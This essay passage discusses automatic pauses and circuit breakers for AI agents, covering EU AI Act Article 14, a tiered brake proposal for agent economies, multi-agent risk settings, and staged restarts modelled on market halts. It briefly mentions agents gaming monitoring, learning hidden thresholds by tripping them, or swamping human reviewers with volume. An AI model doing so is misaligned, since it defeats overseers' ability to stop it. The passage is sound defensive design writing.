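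Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while the systems are in use. The people in charge must be able to override a system's output, and to intervene or use a "stop" button or similar procedure to halt the system in a safe state. The provider must make them aware of the tendency to rely on the system too much. Article 14 covers the same high-risk systems as Article 15, and its duties start on the same postponed dates.

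An automatic brake is compatible with Article 14, which doesn't say that only a person may stop the system. The article requires oversight to be effective and to suit the system's risks and autonomy. A stop button alone arguably fails that test if the system acts too fast for anyone to press it in time. This is an interpretation, and the article doesn't mention automatic brakes.

### Brakes for whole populations of agents

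Both sets of rules assign responsibility to particular companies, but a loop can run through agents that belong to many companies. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes brakes for a future economy in which large numbers of agents trade and delegate work. Monitors would look for warning signs such as a rapid rise in transactions between agents, one group capturing an unusual share of resources, or a surge in new tools.

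The response would come in tiers. The mildest would raise transaction costs or limit the call rate for particular agents or parts of the market, and the most severe would pause all non-essential activity. A halt would automatically send the case for analysis, and full operation would resume once the overseers had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

Tomašev and colleagues want people to check actions with real-world effects, but they warn that a capable system could overwhelm the reviewers with sheer volume. They therefore suggest that automated overseers may need permission to interrupt agents. An interruption would also have to reach any work the agent had delegated. If an agent gives tasks to three others, each of those gives tasks to three more, and each of those does the same, stopping only the first agent leaves 39 running.

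Higher transaction costs would slow agents that respond to prices, but would do little to slow the accounting agent, which kept making expensive calls with its employer's money. Rate limits would slow both, so they seem the better first tier for accidental loops.

The proposal would also hide the monitoring details from the agents so they couldn't game it. Secrecy might also weaken the magnet effect, since traders can't rush to beat a threshold they don't know. However, stock exchanges publish their thresholds, which lets firms prepare and test. Agents could also learn a hidden threshold by tripping it a few times.

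Who can apply such a brake depends on who controls the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings. In the first, a single organisation governs every agent and can stop them all. In the second, several organisations share a platform under agreed rules, and none can act on the whole system alone. In the third, open environments such as the public internet, there is no central authority. The framework also lists "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" as a failure of concern.

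Even in an open environment, a company may not need control over the whole loop. Either bookseller could have ended the price spiral by capping its own price, because the loop had only two links and depended on both. In a loop with many parallel paths, cutting one link may change little. If an agent exchanges messages with 50 others, blocking one of them leaves 49 paths, so the company would have to stop its own agent instead.

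Some parts of these proposals have already been used. Markets have used short automatic pauses and coordinated halts for years, and ordinary software has long limited call rates. AWS Lambda stops a loop after about 16 runs, much like the trading throttle. Automatic stops for advanced agents also exist, though one failed to trigger in September. A pause across agents with many owners and a transaction charge that rises with the danger are still only ideas. Tomašev and colleagues call for prototypes that start with narrow, controllable uses.

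### Pausing first, deciding later

The trading throttle is a middle option in which software slows or pauses the system and a person decides whether to restart it or shut it down. This makes sense because the pause is urgent and the later decision can wait. If software had paused the accounting agent, somebody could have spent half an hour reading the log with almost no further harm. A full shutdown that discards the agent's work rarely needs to be automatic, since the pause has already removed most of the urgency.

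The position is less convincing when the pause causes growing harm, as with a robotaxi stopped in the road. It also doesn't suit the fastest systems. If CME had needed a person to end its five-second pause, the pause would have lasted much longer and might have alarmed traders more. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee judged that the five seconds had worked well but could be too short after major news.

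Combining the two seems best for many agents. After the first alarm, the breaker could pause the agent for a minute and restart it automatically. After a second alarm within the hour, the agent would stay paused until a person checked it. Staff would then not have to handle short false alarms, but would quickly learn of a loop with a lasting cause. The second pause should not disrupt the agent's users much more than the first, or they may rush to finish their work between the two, as China's investors did.

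Human approval adds little protection if the person approves everything. Someone who sees six false alarms for every real one may soon restart agents without reading the log. The software can reduce the damage by restarting the agent slowly, for example at one call a minute for the first ten minutes. A mistaken restart of the accounting agent would then have cost about $33 before the loop became visible again, assuming the average price per call.

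Markets also restart in stages. Since October 2020, CME has reopened stock index futures five minutes before the end of a 15-minute stock market halt, so that futures prices can guide the stock market. CME Group's *Velocity Logic* describes another automatic pause in futures, after which related options stay paused a few seconds longer. A company with 100 paused agents could restart one and watch it before releasing the other 99.

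The designer also has to decide what happens if nobody answers a request for approval. A payment agent can usually stay paused until morning, since most invoices can wait a day. The cooling agent's thermostat can control the server room's cooling overnight, but if the temperature keeps rising, the software should shut the servers down without waiting for approval.
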